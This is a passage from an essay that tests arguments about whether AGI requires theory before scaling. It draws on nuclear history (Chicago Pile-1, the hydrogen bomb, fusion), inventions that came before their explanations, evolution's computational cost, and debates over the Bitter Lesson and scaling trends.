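At a reproduction factor of 0.87, building a bigger pile would have wasted money, so the researchers improved the materials. The uranium oxide Fermi had used to get that figure contained 2 to 5 percent impurities. Oxide with less than 1 percent gave about 0.98 in the spring of 1942, and a still purer supply gave 1.007 in July.

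They got these figures from piles much too small to sustain a reaction. They put a neutron source near the bottom of each pile and counted neutrons at different heights. The count fell exponentially towards the top, and it fell more slowly when the uranium replaced more of the lost neutrons. From the rate of fall and the width of the pile, they could calculate k for an infinitely large pile. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes two test piles that differed only in their graphite, which slows the neutrons. The better graphite raised k from 1.032 to 1.039. The U.S. Department of Energy counts thirty of these small piles before the full-sized one.

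The physicists took this careful approach partly because they were short of material. Smyth says that building a full-sized pile straight away, to the best available design, would probably have been the quickest route to their goal. But they could not get enough material for almost nine months, so they spent the time on small experiments and better calculations. People who cite the project as a model of putting theory first should take into account that its leaders would have built sooner and calculated less if they had had plenty of uranium and graphite.

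Fermi's team assembled the real pile, Chicago Pile-1, in a squash court under the stands of a university stadium in the autumn of 1942. They built it up in layers of graphite and uranium and measured the neutrons at its centre as it grew. If k for an infinite pile had been exactly 1, this count would have risen in proportion to the square of the pile's radius, R. They therefore divided R² by the count, which would have given a constant. Because k was higher than 1, the result fell as the pile grew, and it would reach zero at the size where the reaction could sustain itself:

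| Layers built | Neutron count per minute | R² divided by the count |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | Rises without limit | – |

A straight line through the figures for layers 51 and 54 falls by 5.17 per layer, so it reaches zero after another 1.8 layers, at about layer 56, where Fermi also puts it. A line through the figures for layers 15 and 29 would have given layer 49, so the forecast was already fairly good when the pile was half built, and it improved as the pile approached the critical size. The counts rise faster and faster, and it would be hard to predict the critical point from them alone, but the physicists knew from their theory which quantity to plot instead.

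By the end, Fermi could predict the critical point "almost to the exact brick", according to the U.S. Department of Energy. The earlier forecast from the small piles was a little less accurate. It underestimated k by 0.003 or 0.004, and Fermi's figures imply that it would have led him to expect an effective radius of about 367 centimetres. The finished pile, which was one layer larger than necessary, had an effective radius of about 355 centimetres. The team had enclosed the pile in a huge cloth bag so that they could pump out the air, which absorbs neutrons, but they never had to.

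On 2 December 1942 the physicists withdrew the last neutron-absorbing rod, and the reaction kept growing. With every rod out, the multiplication factor k was only about 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled roughly once a minute. The growth was slow enough to control because about 1 percent of the neutrons from fission emerge after a delay. The physicists had measured this effect beforehand because they knew control would depend on it.

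The pile had the same materials in the same arrangement at layer 54 and layer 57, but a reaction died out at the smaller size and sustained itself at the larger. This undermines the general principle behind the different-process argument, that enlarging a system only gives you more of what it already does. The narrower claim still holds, because the larger pile still produced only fission.

The theory-first argument is much stronger here. Because the physicists could calculate k for an infinite pile, they knew that enlarging the pile would never sustain a chain reaction at 0.87 but would at 1.04. Before the pile had run, the army was confident enough to negotiate with the chemical company DuPont over a $350 million plant based on it. Someone without the theory would have seen only that bigger piles lost a smaller share of their neutrons, which was true in both cases.

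AI developers are closer to that person's position. The 2022 scaling law also includes a value for infinite size, the lowest possible loss E, but nobody knows what loss AGI requires. Current methods could therefore be at the equivalent of 0.87 or 1.04, and the steady improvement of larger models is consistent with either.

### The hydrogen bomb

Physicists were already thinking about fusion weapons before the Chicago pile ran. At a summer study in Berkeley in 1942, they quickly agreed that a fission bomb was possible in principle once they had the material for it. Physics Today's *Hans in War and Peace* reports that they spent much of their time on a fusion weapon triggered by a fission explosion. One of them was Hans Bethe, who had worked out how fusion powers the stars.

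The original hope was that a fission explosion would ignite the fusion fuel, which would then keep burning by itself. Bethe (1982), in *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, describes how this plan failed. Edward Teller, its main advocate, found a serious difficulty during the war. His group's later calculations were more encouraging, but they left out important factors because no computer of the time could handle the full problem. Teller nevertheless pressed for a full-scale programme in the autumn of 1949, and President Truman approved one in January 1950. In his *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Bethe said there was "really no clear technical program that could be followed" at that point.

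Later that year the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleague Cornelius Everett checked part of the plan without a fast computer. They found that the earlier calculations were wrong and that the device would need an extraordinary amount of tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen. Ulam and Fermi then found further problems. The scientists learned without building the device that it was unlikely to work.

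Los Alamos, the laboratory responsible for the bomb, still went ahead with a fusion experiment in the Pacific in May 1951. It succeeded, as most of the laboratory's scientists had expected, but they thought it largely pointless because it did not address the problem Ulam had found. An impressive demonstration can do nothing to solve the hardest part of a problem. Bethe complains that writers later credited this success with producing the idea that saved the project, when in fact the idea came first.

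The new idea took shape between January and May 1951. Teller and Ulam published half of it within the laboratory in March, and Teller thought of the rest within a month. Bethe thought it was about as surprising as the discovery of fission had been to physicists. He believed that concentrated work on the old plan "would never have led to" the new one. He wrote that such miracles do happen in science but that "it would be folly to count on their occurrence", and he worried that officials would start to expect them in other fields.

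This episode is the best historical support for the different-process argument. Neither stronger fission explosions nor more effort on the original plan would have been enough, and the project needed an idea that nobody had. But Bethe goes on to list what else it needed:

- a large team of capable people
- highly efficient fission bombs
- high-speed computers

Money and steady improvement could supply all of these requirements. Los Alamos increased its theoretical staff from 22 to 35 during 1950 alone. By 1952, computers could do in days what had taken months with 1947 methods. Bethe thought the fission bomb was perhaps the most important requirement, and that the laboratory did not have good enough fission bombs until 1950 or 1951. If Teller and Ulam had come up with their idea in 1946, they would still have had to wait. With everything else in place, the first full test followed about twenty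 months after their paper. Ulam had also found his part of the idea while studying fission weapons, so work on the old technology helped produce the new idea as well as carry it out.

Bethe was not a neutral witness. He wrote the essay in 1954 to answer a book that gave Los Alamos no credit, and he admits he joined the work hoping to prove such weapons impossible. Nobody can test his claim that the old plan would never have led to the new one, and the claim supported his argument that an earlier crash programme would have been a waste. Still, it is clear enough that the plan people had pursued for years failed and a different one then succeeded.

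The hydrogen bomb fits the scale-plus-ideas claim well but the theory-first argument only partly. Theory was excellent for ruling out designs, because calculation exposed a bad plan before anyone wasted years building it. But although physicists had understood the basic fusion reactions since the 1930s, that knowledge did not give them a workable design. At the end of 1950, a well-informed sceptic could have shown in detail why the only serious plan would fail, yet physicists found the solution a few months later.

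### Fusion power

Within a year of the moonshine speech, Rutherford and two colleagues at Cambridge, Mark Oliphant and Paul Harteck, fired nuclei of heavy hydrogen at heavy hydrogen and fused some of them. Rutherford's objection to proton beams applied here too, because most of the particles lost their energy without fusing. Getting useful power requires heating the fuel until its nuclei collide hard enough to fuse without a beam, and then keeping the heat in.

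In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson calculated how well a reactor would have to do this. In the modern version of his rule, you multiply three quantities: the number of fuel nuclei in a cubic metre, their temperature, and the time for which the fuel holds its heat. With the temperature in thousands of electronvolts and the time in seconds, the answer has to reach about 3 × 10^21 for the usual fuel. A tokamak might hold 10^20 nuclei per cubic metre, which makes the fuel some 250,000 times thinner than air, at a temperature of 15, or about 170 million degrees. It would then have to hold its heat for two seconds:

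10^20 × 15 × 2 = 3 × 10^21

Physicists have therefore known for about seventy years what they need to achieve. They are less good at predicting whether a given machine will achieve it, because turbulence carries heat out of the fuel and nobody can calculate its effects completely from first principles. The designers of ITER relied on a formula fitted to measurements from many smaller tokamaks. In this formula, the time for which the fuel holds its heat grows as the size of the machine to the power 1.97, so doubling the size makes it 3.9 times as long if everything else stays the same. ITER is about twice as wide as JET, the large European tokamak whose results helped to fix the formula.

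Critics cite fusion as a process that people fully understand, but the largest fusion project relies on extrapolating a scaling law beyond the available data. This weakens any version of the theory-first argument that requires a complete explanation before anyone trusts a trend. The comparison with AI is still unequal, because fusion engineers know what value their trend has to reach, and they know fusion is possible because they have already produced it.

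The National Ignition Facility in California instead uses lasers to compress and heat a tiny capsule of fuel. Its managers had detailed computer simulations and planned to reach ignition by 2012, but they missed that date by a decade. On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and fusion released 3.15, the first time a controlled fusion experiment had released more energy than went into its target. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules of electricity, so the fusion output was roughly 1 percent of what the shot consumed. By April 2025 the facility had raised the output to 8.6 megajoules, still far below what a power station would need.

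Tokamaks have come close to the same point without passing it. In 1997 JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating, a Q of about 0.67. ITER's builders are aiming for 500 megawatts from 50, a Q of 10, but the machine will not generate electricity. Under their 2024 schedule, it will not run on the fuel mixture a power station would use until 2039. *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion* used 2035 as the target date for positive energy, so the date it chose for comparison has since slipped. Private companies hope to reach positive energy sooner with smaller machines and stronger magnets. As of the end of 2026, nobody has a working fusion power station.

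The literal claim behind the different-process argument holds up well, since the world has more than 400 fission reactors and still no fusion power. Nuclear history gives the fusion-delay argument more limited support. Fusion shows that people can understand a process, know exactly what a machine has to do and still need many decades to build it, so AGI might not follow quickly from a theory of intelligence.

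However, the fusion-delay argument also depends on the premise that a process we understand less will take longer, and the comparison with fission contradicts this. By 1934 physicists had deliberately produced fusion, but the one man who had split uranium had mistaken the result for something else. Anyone who then ranked future sources of nuclear power by how well people understood them would have put fusion first and left out fission. Yet fission went from an unexplained laboratory result to a working reactor in four years, because a large enough pile of uranium and graphite sustains the reaction at room temperature. Fusion needs fuel at more than 100 million degrees, which is still difficult even though physicists have understood the reaction for ninety years.

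## Things that worked before anyone could explain them

The understanding-first argument is about breakthroughs in general, so it can be tested against technologies outside nuclear physics. AI researchers were already arguing over such technologies before language models became famous.

### The alchemy dispute of 2017

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht won an award at a leading machine-learning conference for a paper they had written ten years earlier. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become "alchemy". According to the blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that it relied more and more on tricks that work well but that people understand very poorly. The post also compares cryptography, before it had its modern mathematical foundations, to alchemy.

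Yann LeCun thought the charge was insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he replied that in the history of technology, working devices "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". His examples were the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He argued that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. As a warning, he pointed out that researchers in his own field had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks often worked, because nobody could prove that training them would succeed.

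LeCun's list is less decisive than it looks, because each device involves more than one theory. Radio came before Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948, but James Clerk Maxwell's equations had predicted radio waves about twenty years before anyone produced them. Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer on paper in 1936, before anybody built an electronic one.

Within days of the speech, Rahimi and Recht (2017) wrote in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that they did not want the field to slow down. They wanted better experiments more than new mathematics. For example, engineers adjust a network's design until the standard training method works well on it. Another method can then reduce training error faster but do worse on new data, so the standard method may look special only because everyone has selected networks that suit it. Simple controlled experiments can expose this illusion.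 Rahimi and Recht also conceded that one of their examples of fragile training was a software bug that rounded a setting of 0.999 to 1. Hutson reports in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* that Rahimi and his collaborators followed the speech with a paper documenting more cases and proposing remedies.

The two sides disagreed about how much effort a successful field should put into explaining its successes. Neither claimed that breakthroughs have to wait for theory. LeCun's view also does not commit him to scaling, since he has said that larger language models will not reach human-level AI.

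### The steam engine

Thomas Newcomen built the first widely used steam engine in 1712, more than a century before thermodynamics. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, and a spray of cold water condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. The atmosphere then pushed the piston down. If the vacuum were perfect, the air would press on a piston 53 centimetres wide with the weight of about 2.3 tonnes.

That design makes little sense to anyone who doesn't know that air has weight. *The Past and Future of Innovation*, the Nobel lecture of the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2025), traces the steps that led to the engine. Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643, Otto von Guericke invented the vacuum pump, and Denis Papin made a model steam engine. In *Why Was the Industrial Revolution a European Phenomenon?*, Mokyr (2002) considers knowledge of atmospheric pressure more critical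 to the invention than coal or skill in working iron. Historians don't know how much of this science Newcomen, an ironmonger, had read.

No one had a theory of how heat produces work. In 1765 James Watt realised that Newcomen's engine wasted most of its steam reheating a cylinder that a spray of water had just cooled. He condensed the steam in a separate vessel instead, which cut fuel use by more than half. Watt had measured steam carefully and knew that turning boiling water into steam takes a great deal of heat, but he could not have calculated an engine's maximum possible efficiency.

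Sadi Carnot found the principle in 1824, and physicists later put it in its modern form. The largest fraction of heat that an engine can turn into work is 1 − Tc/Th, where Th is the temperature of the steam and Tc that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is

1 − 313/373 = 0.16

or 16 percent. Watt's engines managed roughly 3 percent. Steam at 200°C raises the limit to 34 percent, which explains why hot, high-pressure steam is worth the trouble.

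From 1811, mines in Cornwall regularly published how much water each steam engine pumped per bushel of coal, so engineers could see which designs did best and copy them. The average amount pumped per bushel roughly tripled by the 1840s, when hardly any engineers had read Carnot's theory of heat engines. With good measurements and plenty of engines to compare, they improved the technology for decades without the theory.

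### Powered flight

The theory of lift available in the nineteenth century was worse than none. One rule, derived from Newton's mechanics, treated air as separate particles that strike the underside of a wing. For a flat wing tilted at 5 degrees, it gives a lift coefficient, a number that measures how much lift a wing gets from its shape and angle, of

2 × (sin 5°)² = 0.015

Modern theory gives a long, thin wing at the same angle a lift coefficient of 2π × sin 5°, or 0.55, which is 36 times the old rule's figure. Anyone who trusted the old rule would have thought practical wings were hopeless.

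Wilbur and Orville Wright worked from measurements instead. They calculated lift with this formula:

L = k × S × V² × C

L is the lift in pounds, S is the wing's area in square feet, and V is the airspeed in miles per hour. C is the lift coefficient, which the Wright brothers took from a table of measurements by the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal. The constant k, which converts speed into pressure, had an accepted value of 0.005. But their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they expected.

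In the autumn of 1901, the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel, a wooden box six feet long with a fan at one end, and measured the lift and drag of about 50 miniature wings. From their glider flights, they concluded that k, the constant in the lift equation, should be about 0.0033. For a wing of 290 square feet at 20 miles per hour, with a lift coefficient of 0.5, the old value of 0.005 gives 290 pounds of lift and the new one gives 191. The rest of the shortfall in their gliders' lift came largely from using Lilienthal's table for wings of a different shape. The brothers' own tables showed that long, narrow wings work better, and their 1902 glider, based on these results, flew well. They also used the tables to design their propellers, treating each blade as a rotating wing. Their powered aircraft flew in December 1903.

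An explanation of lift was only just emerging when the Wrights built their aircraft. Martin Kutta published part of it in Germany in 1902, and Ludwig Prandtl's theory of real wings followed during the First World War. Much like AI developers, the Wrights had a predictive law and a design rule without an explanation, and they tested small versions before building a large one. But the Wrights, unlike AI developers, knew exactly what result they needed, because an aircraft flies when its lift equals its weight.

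The work of their rival Samuel Langley shows how enlarging a successful machine can go wrong. In 1896 his unmanned, steam-powered model flew more than half a mile. He then built a piloted version with about three and a half times the wingspan, and it fell into the Potomac twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights succeeded. Making every part 3.5 times as long multiplies the wing area by about 12 but the weight by 43, so each part of the wing has to carry much more. Langley compensated with a more powerful engine and a lighter structure, but the structure was too weak and the pilot had little control, problems that hadn't appeared in the small model.

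### Vaccination

Edward Jenner had even less theory than the Wrights. Country people in England believed that milkmaids who had caught cowpox, a mild disease, could not catch smallpox. Before Jenner, a farmer named Benjamin Jesty had infected his family with cowpox because of this belief. Undark's *From Cows to Covid, the Spooky Origins of Vaccines* (2021) reports that when a surgeon deliberately exposed Jesty's sons to smallpox 15 years later, they had none of the typical symptoms.

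Doctors at the time often infected people with a little smallpox, because the illness was usually milder than one caught naturally and protected them afterwards. This practice gave Jenner a clear way to test whether cowpox also protected people from smallpox. In 1796 he infected an eight-year-old boy with matter from a milkmaid's cowpox sores, then exposed him to smallpox, and the boy stayed well.

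Jenner did not know why cowpox protected people from smallpox. Boylston (2013) explains that nobody knew what germs were, so nobody could be certain that an infection would always produce the same result. Jenner's doubtful theory was that cowpox began as "grease", an infection of horses' hooves, and changed when it reached cows. If so, it might change again as it passed between people, which gave him a reason to test it. When cowpox returned to the neighbourhood in 1798, he infected one patient, took fluid from the sores to infect a second after 12 days, and used the second to infect several more after another eight. Four children then received it from one of those. Jenner found that cowpox still gave protection after being passed from person to person, so doctors could spread the vaccine without a supply of infected cows.

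The first vaccine made in a laboratory came more than 80 years after Jenner's. Jenner had been lucky that smallpox had a mild natural relative, and nobody knew how to create an equivalent for other diseases. Louis Pasteur, who believed that particular germs caused particular diseases, learned to weaken the germs, starting with chicken cholera in 1879. *Vaccinations in earlier centuries* notes that he adopted the word "vaccination" in Jenner's honour. Pasteur still could not explain how the body becomes immune.

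Smallpox vaccination worked well enough to eradicate the disease by 1980. For eight decades, not knowing why it worked kept people from extending the idea to other diseases, but did much less to limit its use against smallpox. This matters for AGI, which has to be general, because a method can work very well on the tasks it suits and still leave its users with no idea how to extend it to the rest.

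### Stalled practice and forgotten failures

People can even lose a technique that works if they don't know why it works. The Royal Navy almost eliminated scurvy after it began to issue lemon juice widely in 1795, but nobody knew what in the juice prevented the disease, and many people credited the acid. In the 1860s the navy therefore saw no harm in switching to West Indian limes, which are just as sour but protect much less well. Steamships had made most voyages too short for scurvy to develop, which hid the mistake. When polar explorers fell ill again, some doctors stopped believing in citrus juice and blamed tainted meat. Researchers began to resolve the confusion in 1907, when they found they could give guinea pigs scurvy by changing their diet. Chemists identified vitamin C in the early 1930s.

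Alchemy, which Dreyfus and later Rahimi used as an example, stalled more completely. Mokyr points out in *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology* that it occupied some of the best minds of the scientific revolution, including Isaac Newton. It was in sharp decline by 1780, and nineteenth-century chemists knew enough to see that seeking the philosopher's stone was a waste of talent. Alchemists had made useful discoveries, but without a theory of the elements they could not tell that their main goal was out of reach.

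People remember alchemy partly because Newton practised it. They have forgotten most other failed attempts, which biases any list like LeCun's. Suppose inventors start 1,000 projects without a theory and 50 with one, and 20 of each succeed. Half of the recorded successes will have come without a theory, which makes theory look unimportant, even though the success rate was 2 percent without one and 40 percent with one. The famous cases can therefore show that a breakthrough doesn't always need a theory, but not how often people succeed without one. Nobody can calculate the real rates, because nobody has a complete list of failures.

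### Why unexplained techniques tend to stop improving

Mokyr's work suggests a better premise for the critics than the claim that breakthroughs require a prior theory. He distinguishes knowledge of how to do things from knowledge of what nature is like, and calls the knowledge of nature that a technique relies on its epistemic base. At its narrowest, this base contains only the fact that the technique works. People can discover some techniques with a base this narrow, by accident or by trial and error. Other techniques need a wider one. Mokyr finds it hard to imagine, for example, anyone stumbling on computer-aided design software.

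A narrow knowledge base matters more after an invention than before it, because people who don't know why something works can't easily tell which changes will improve it, which will waste time, or where else they could use it. Mokyr argues that this is why inventions before 1750 tended to plateau. In shipbuilding, textile machinery, firearms and pumps, he finds breakthroughs followed by smaller and smaller improvements. This stopped happening after about 1820, because people increasingly understood their techniques and the techniques gave them new things to study.

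In 1909 Alfred Wilm discovered by accident that a heated and quenched aluminium alloy hardens over the following week, and aircraft makers came to depend on the process. Metallurgists took years to find even a partial explanation. Electron microscopes eventually showed that tiny particles form inside the metal and strengthen it, and engineers then used the principle on many other alloys. Doctors similarly prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers discovered how it works, and that discovery led to a series of new painkillers.

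The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) endorsed this part of Mokyr's work when it awarded him half of the Nobel prize in economics. The Academy said that for innovations to keep following one another, people need scientific explanations of why things work, as well as knowing that they do. Econlib draws the same contrast using the spinning jenny, a machine for spinning several threads at once. James Hargreaves made it by tinkering, without a scientific principle, but this kind of know-how can run into dead ends.

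Critics of scaling could therefore argue that AI may keep producing impressive systems without a theory, but that progress will fade before AGI unless somebody explains why the methods work. The successes of Newcomen, the Wrights and Jenner are consistent with this premise, but they contradict the simpler claim that success requires full understanding.

The premise is still hard to apply to AI. Mokyr's epistemic base doesn't have to be scientific theory, or even true. People drained swamps because they thought bad air caused malaria, and the draining worked. He also counts plain regularities, such as a catalogue of trade winds, as knowledge of nature. By this standard, scaling laws and rules for setting learning rates already give AI a much wider base than the bare fact that training works. Mokyr also notes that in the last two centuries the base has often widened after an invention, sometimes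 because of it. He includes AI among the research tools that could speed this up, and in his lecture he calls it "a fabulous RA", or research assistant.

The history is also disputed. Mokyr admits that his statements about how little people knew before 1750 are "provocative and perhaps even irresponsible", because it is hard to measure how much a society knows. *Bottom-up or top-down?* describes a continuing debate over how much formal science contributed to the Industrial Revolution, and cites historians who credit earlier progress mainly to small improvements by unknown craftsmen. The Cornish engines partly support their view. AI developers can also run far more experiments than an eighteenth-century pump maker could, so even if their methods do plateau, they may get much further first.

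Mokyr's argument doesn't establish how much a technique will improve before it plateaus. A technique can stop improving after it has done what people wanted, as smallpox vaccination showed. A critic who wanted to use his work against the scaling-only claim would need separate evidence that current methods will level off short of AGI.

### Evolution as a search without a theory

Evolution produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how intelligence works. Organisms varied, some left more offspring than others, and over a few billion years this process led to humans. This is a counterexample to the idea that general intelligence can come only from someone who already knows how it works. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared it to flight, where birds, bats and insects were proof that heavy objects could fly long before people managed it.

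The step from evolution to engineering needs more care. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of the argument. In the first, blind evolution found intelligence, so the problem can't be extremely hard and engineers will probably solve it too. This requires independent reason to think engineers are good at such problems. In the second, engineers could repeat the search by simulating evolution on fast computers.

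To see whether the second version is practical, Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computation evolution used. They assume 10^19 insects with 100,000 neurons each, and add a factor of ten for other animals, which makes 10^25 neurons alive at any time. A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than real time:

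10^25 × 1,000 × 10^9 = 10^37 operations per second

The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 operations per second. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, so closing the gap at that rate would have taken about 140 years. Shulman and Bostrom's estimates range from 10^31 to 10^44, although the least demanding neuron model they mention would give 10^34. An engineer could avoid much of evolution's waste, since evolution wasn't aimed at intelligence and much of its selection was for other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom say this could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, which leaves the argument undecided.

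Training a neural network moves in calculated steps, whereas evolution tried random changes. This makes training far more efficient, but it also searches a narrower range, because people have already chosen the network's design, while evolution had to find the brain's design too. Evolution's success is therefore better evidence that some blind search can produce general intelligence than that training a neural network will.

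A subtler objection is that we could not have observed evolution fail to produce intelligence. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The intelligent inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved almost everywhere. Our existence may therefore be no evidence of how hard the search was. This is an extreme form of the bias of forgotten failures, because the unsuccessful planets have nobody to record the failure.

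How serious this is depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from your own existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random sample from all observers of a certain kind. Every such observer lives where intelligence evolved, so you can't infer from your existence whether that was likely. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours theories on which there are more observers. It overwhelmingly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, but Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence.

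They therefore look for evidence that doesn't have this bias. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses and crows have both developed learning, memory and tool use outside the human line. Our existence didn't require them to do so, which suggests that these abilities are not extraordinarily hard to evolve once animals have nervous systems. This doesn't rule out luck in the origin of nervous systems, or a difficult step between a crow's abilities and ours.

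The timing of evolution also makes it unlikely that intelligence required a long series of hard steps. A step is hard if it would normally take longer than a planet can support life. The chance of completing n hard steps in a given time grows as that time to the power n. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable period, so if there had been seven hard steps, only 0.8^7, or 21 percent, of planets that produced intelligence would have done so this early. With 20 steps, the figure falls to about 1 percent. The same reasoning implies that there was probably at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

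Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution but does not "cripple" it. Their result counts against the view that evolution needed many separate lucky steps to get from apes to human intelligence. It is compatible with one such step, which is all that David Deutsch's theory of a single missing idea requires.

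## Forecasting from a trend that nobody can fully explain

Evolution shows that a search without a theory can produce general intelligence, but it doesn't show that today's methods are close to producing it. Proponents of scaling rely on trends to argue that they are. AI systems have kept improving as developers gave them more computation, and a pattern this regular is some evidence about the next few years even if nobody knows what causes it. When Patel asked Dario Amodei in 2023 why scaling works, Amodei said "we still don't know" and called it "almost entirely an empirical fact".

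### The Bitter Lesson

Proponents often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) looks back over 70 years of AI research and finds the same pattern in one field after another. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Then progress stalls, and somebody overtakes them with a general method, either search or learning, that uses far more computation.

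Most computer-chess researchers had worked on programs that used human understanding of the game. They were dismayed when Deep Blue won by using search in 1997, and objected that people don't play chess that way. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, in programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract.

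Sutton does offer a cause for this pattern. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but a research project is too short for the change to matter much, so researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after a decade. A general method can use all of the extra computation, while a program made of hand-written rules gains very little from it.

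This explains why general methods beat the alternatives, but they could win in every field and still stop short of AGI. The essay also leaves more for researchers to discover than its reputation suggests. Sutton thinks the contents of minds are too complex to build in by hand, so researchers should build in only methods that let a system make its own discoveries. Someone still has to find those methods, and in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that "you need fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation.

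Sutton doubts that language models are the right method. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an intelligent system has to learn what will happen if it acts. He thinks these models have no real goal, so they get no feedback in ordinary use on whether they said the right thing, and they don't go on learning from what happens next. Patel objected that reinforcement learning does give them goals, such as solving a mathematics problem. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of a mathematical step but has to learn about the physical world from experience.

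Patel then asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that they could in principle, but said that in practice starting from human knowledge has "always turned out to be bad", perhaps because researchers become attached to it.

His lesson therefore supports two opposite forecasts. Language models use enormous amounts of computation, like the methods that won in chess and Go, but they get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote, like the methods that lost. In 2026 Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the models are both a positive and a negative example, and that fluent language is "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He has co-founded a company to build systems that learn continually from experience, so he has a stake in the answer. Whatever his motives, to apply a historical pattern to a new case you have to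 know which features of the old cases mattered, and you can't learn that from the pattern alone. Sutton told Patel that the bitter lesson is an observation about one period of 70 years and need not hold for the next 70.

### Why GPT-3 persuaded Gwern

Gwern Branwen drew a bolder conclusion from a much shorter record. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Branwen had expected the returns from size to start falling off at around 100 billion, but they hadn't. GPT-3 could also learn new tasks from a few examples, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Improvement with size followed a smooth curve that matched a published forecast, which is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards.

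*The Scaling Hypothesis* also suggests why scale might work. A large network can represent a vast number of smaller programs, and training gradually favours the ones that predict best. Early on, these programs have memorised pieces of the text. But the internet contains far too many sums to memorise, so with enough data and training, the simplest program that predicts them correctly is one that can add. In the same way, training on thousands of kinds of task favours a general procedure for learning new ones.

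Gwern offers this explanation tentatively, as a mixture of several theories, but some experiments fit it. When researchers trained programs on hundreds of levels of a computer game, the programs learned each level separately and got worse at the others. With thousands of levels, they started to cope with levels they had never seen. In *Dario Amodei*, Amodei tells Patel that he remembers something similar from OpenAI. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of mostly fiction, and its gains carried over poorly to other text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web, and when he gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it could roughly work out how the two were related.

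An explanation like this would help a forecaster more than the trend itself, because it implies where scaling should fail. If a system generalises only when its training data is too varied to memorise, it should do badly at work for which varied data is scarce, such as Yarrow Bouchard's examples of psychotherapy and business negotiation.

### Deutsch's objection

David Deutsch rejects forecasts based on unexplained trends. He likens predicting that a trend will continue, without a good explanation of its cause, to saying that a wizard did it. He thinks science progresses by finding explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that changing their details would spoil them. For example, the tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons in a way that requires summer in the north to coincide with winter in the south, and nobody can adjust the explanation to allow anything else.

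Bouchard objects to forecasting AGI from the past improvement of language models. The models improved for known reasons, mainly more computation and data, and Bouchard argues that these are close to their limits. Forecasters who expect the trend to continue have to assume that a new cause will take over. They usually point to the growing numbers of researchers, papers and dollars, but nobody knows how many of these it takes to produce a particular idea. Bouchard says the next idea could take 2 years, 20 or 200.

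Bouchard also asks what people would have expected if language models had made no progress in the previous seven years. Somebody could have invented a far more efficient kind of reinforcement learning at any point in those years, just as somebody could now, but hardly anyone would have forecast it. Bouchard therefore suspects that people forecast it today only because they want the trend to continue.

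Deutsch is right that a trend is not an explanation, but a forecast can succeed without one. Babylonian astronomers predicted possible eclipses from an 18-year cycle they found in their records, without knowing what causes an eclipse. They had centuries of observations of the thing they were predicting, and the motions behind the cycle were not changing.

Computer chips show how forecasting from an unexplained trend can fail. Between 1990 and 2004 the clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop processors, which is the number of basic steps they take each second, rose about 115-fold, from 33 million to 3.8 billion. At that rate it would have passed 400 billion by 2018, but the fastest processor that year ran at about 5 billion. Engineers had kept the chips cool by lowering the voltage as they made transistors smaller, and they could no longer lower it enough. Meanwhile the number of transistors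 on a chip kept growing. Anyone who understood the cause could see the limit coming, but nobody could have told from the two trends alone which one would stop.

Bouchard's argument is therefore strongest when a trend has a known cause that is running out, and much weaker as a general rule against forecasting from trends. Bouchard also relies on trends, because the claim that reinforcement learning is reaching its limits extends lines on OpenAI's graphs whose slopes nobody has fully explained either.

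### Loss, test scores and AGI

People can forecast AI progress by extending any of several trends, and some support a forecast much better than others. Loss is the safest to extend because a scaling law predicts the same quantity that researchers measured, and it has held over a very wide range of sizes. The main dangers are that the constants are slightly wrong and that developers run out of training text or money.

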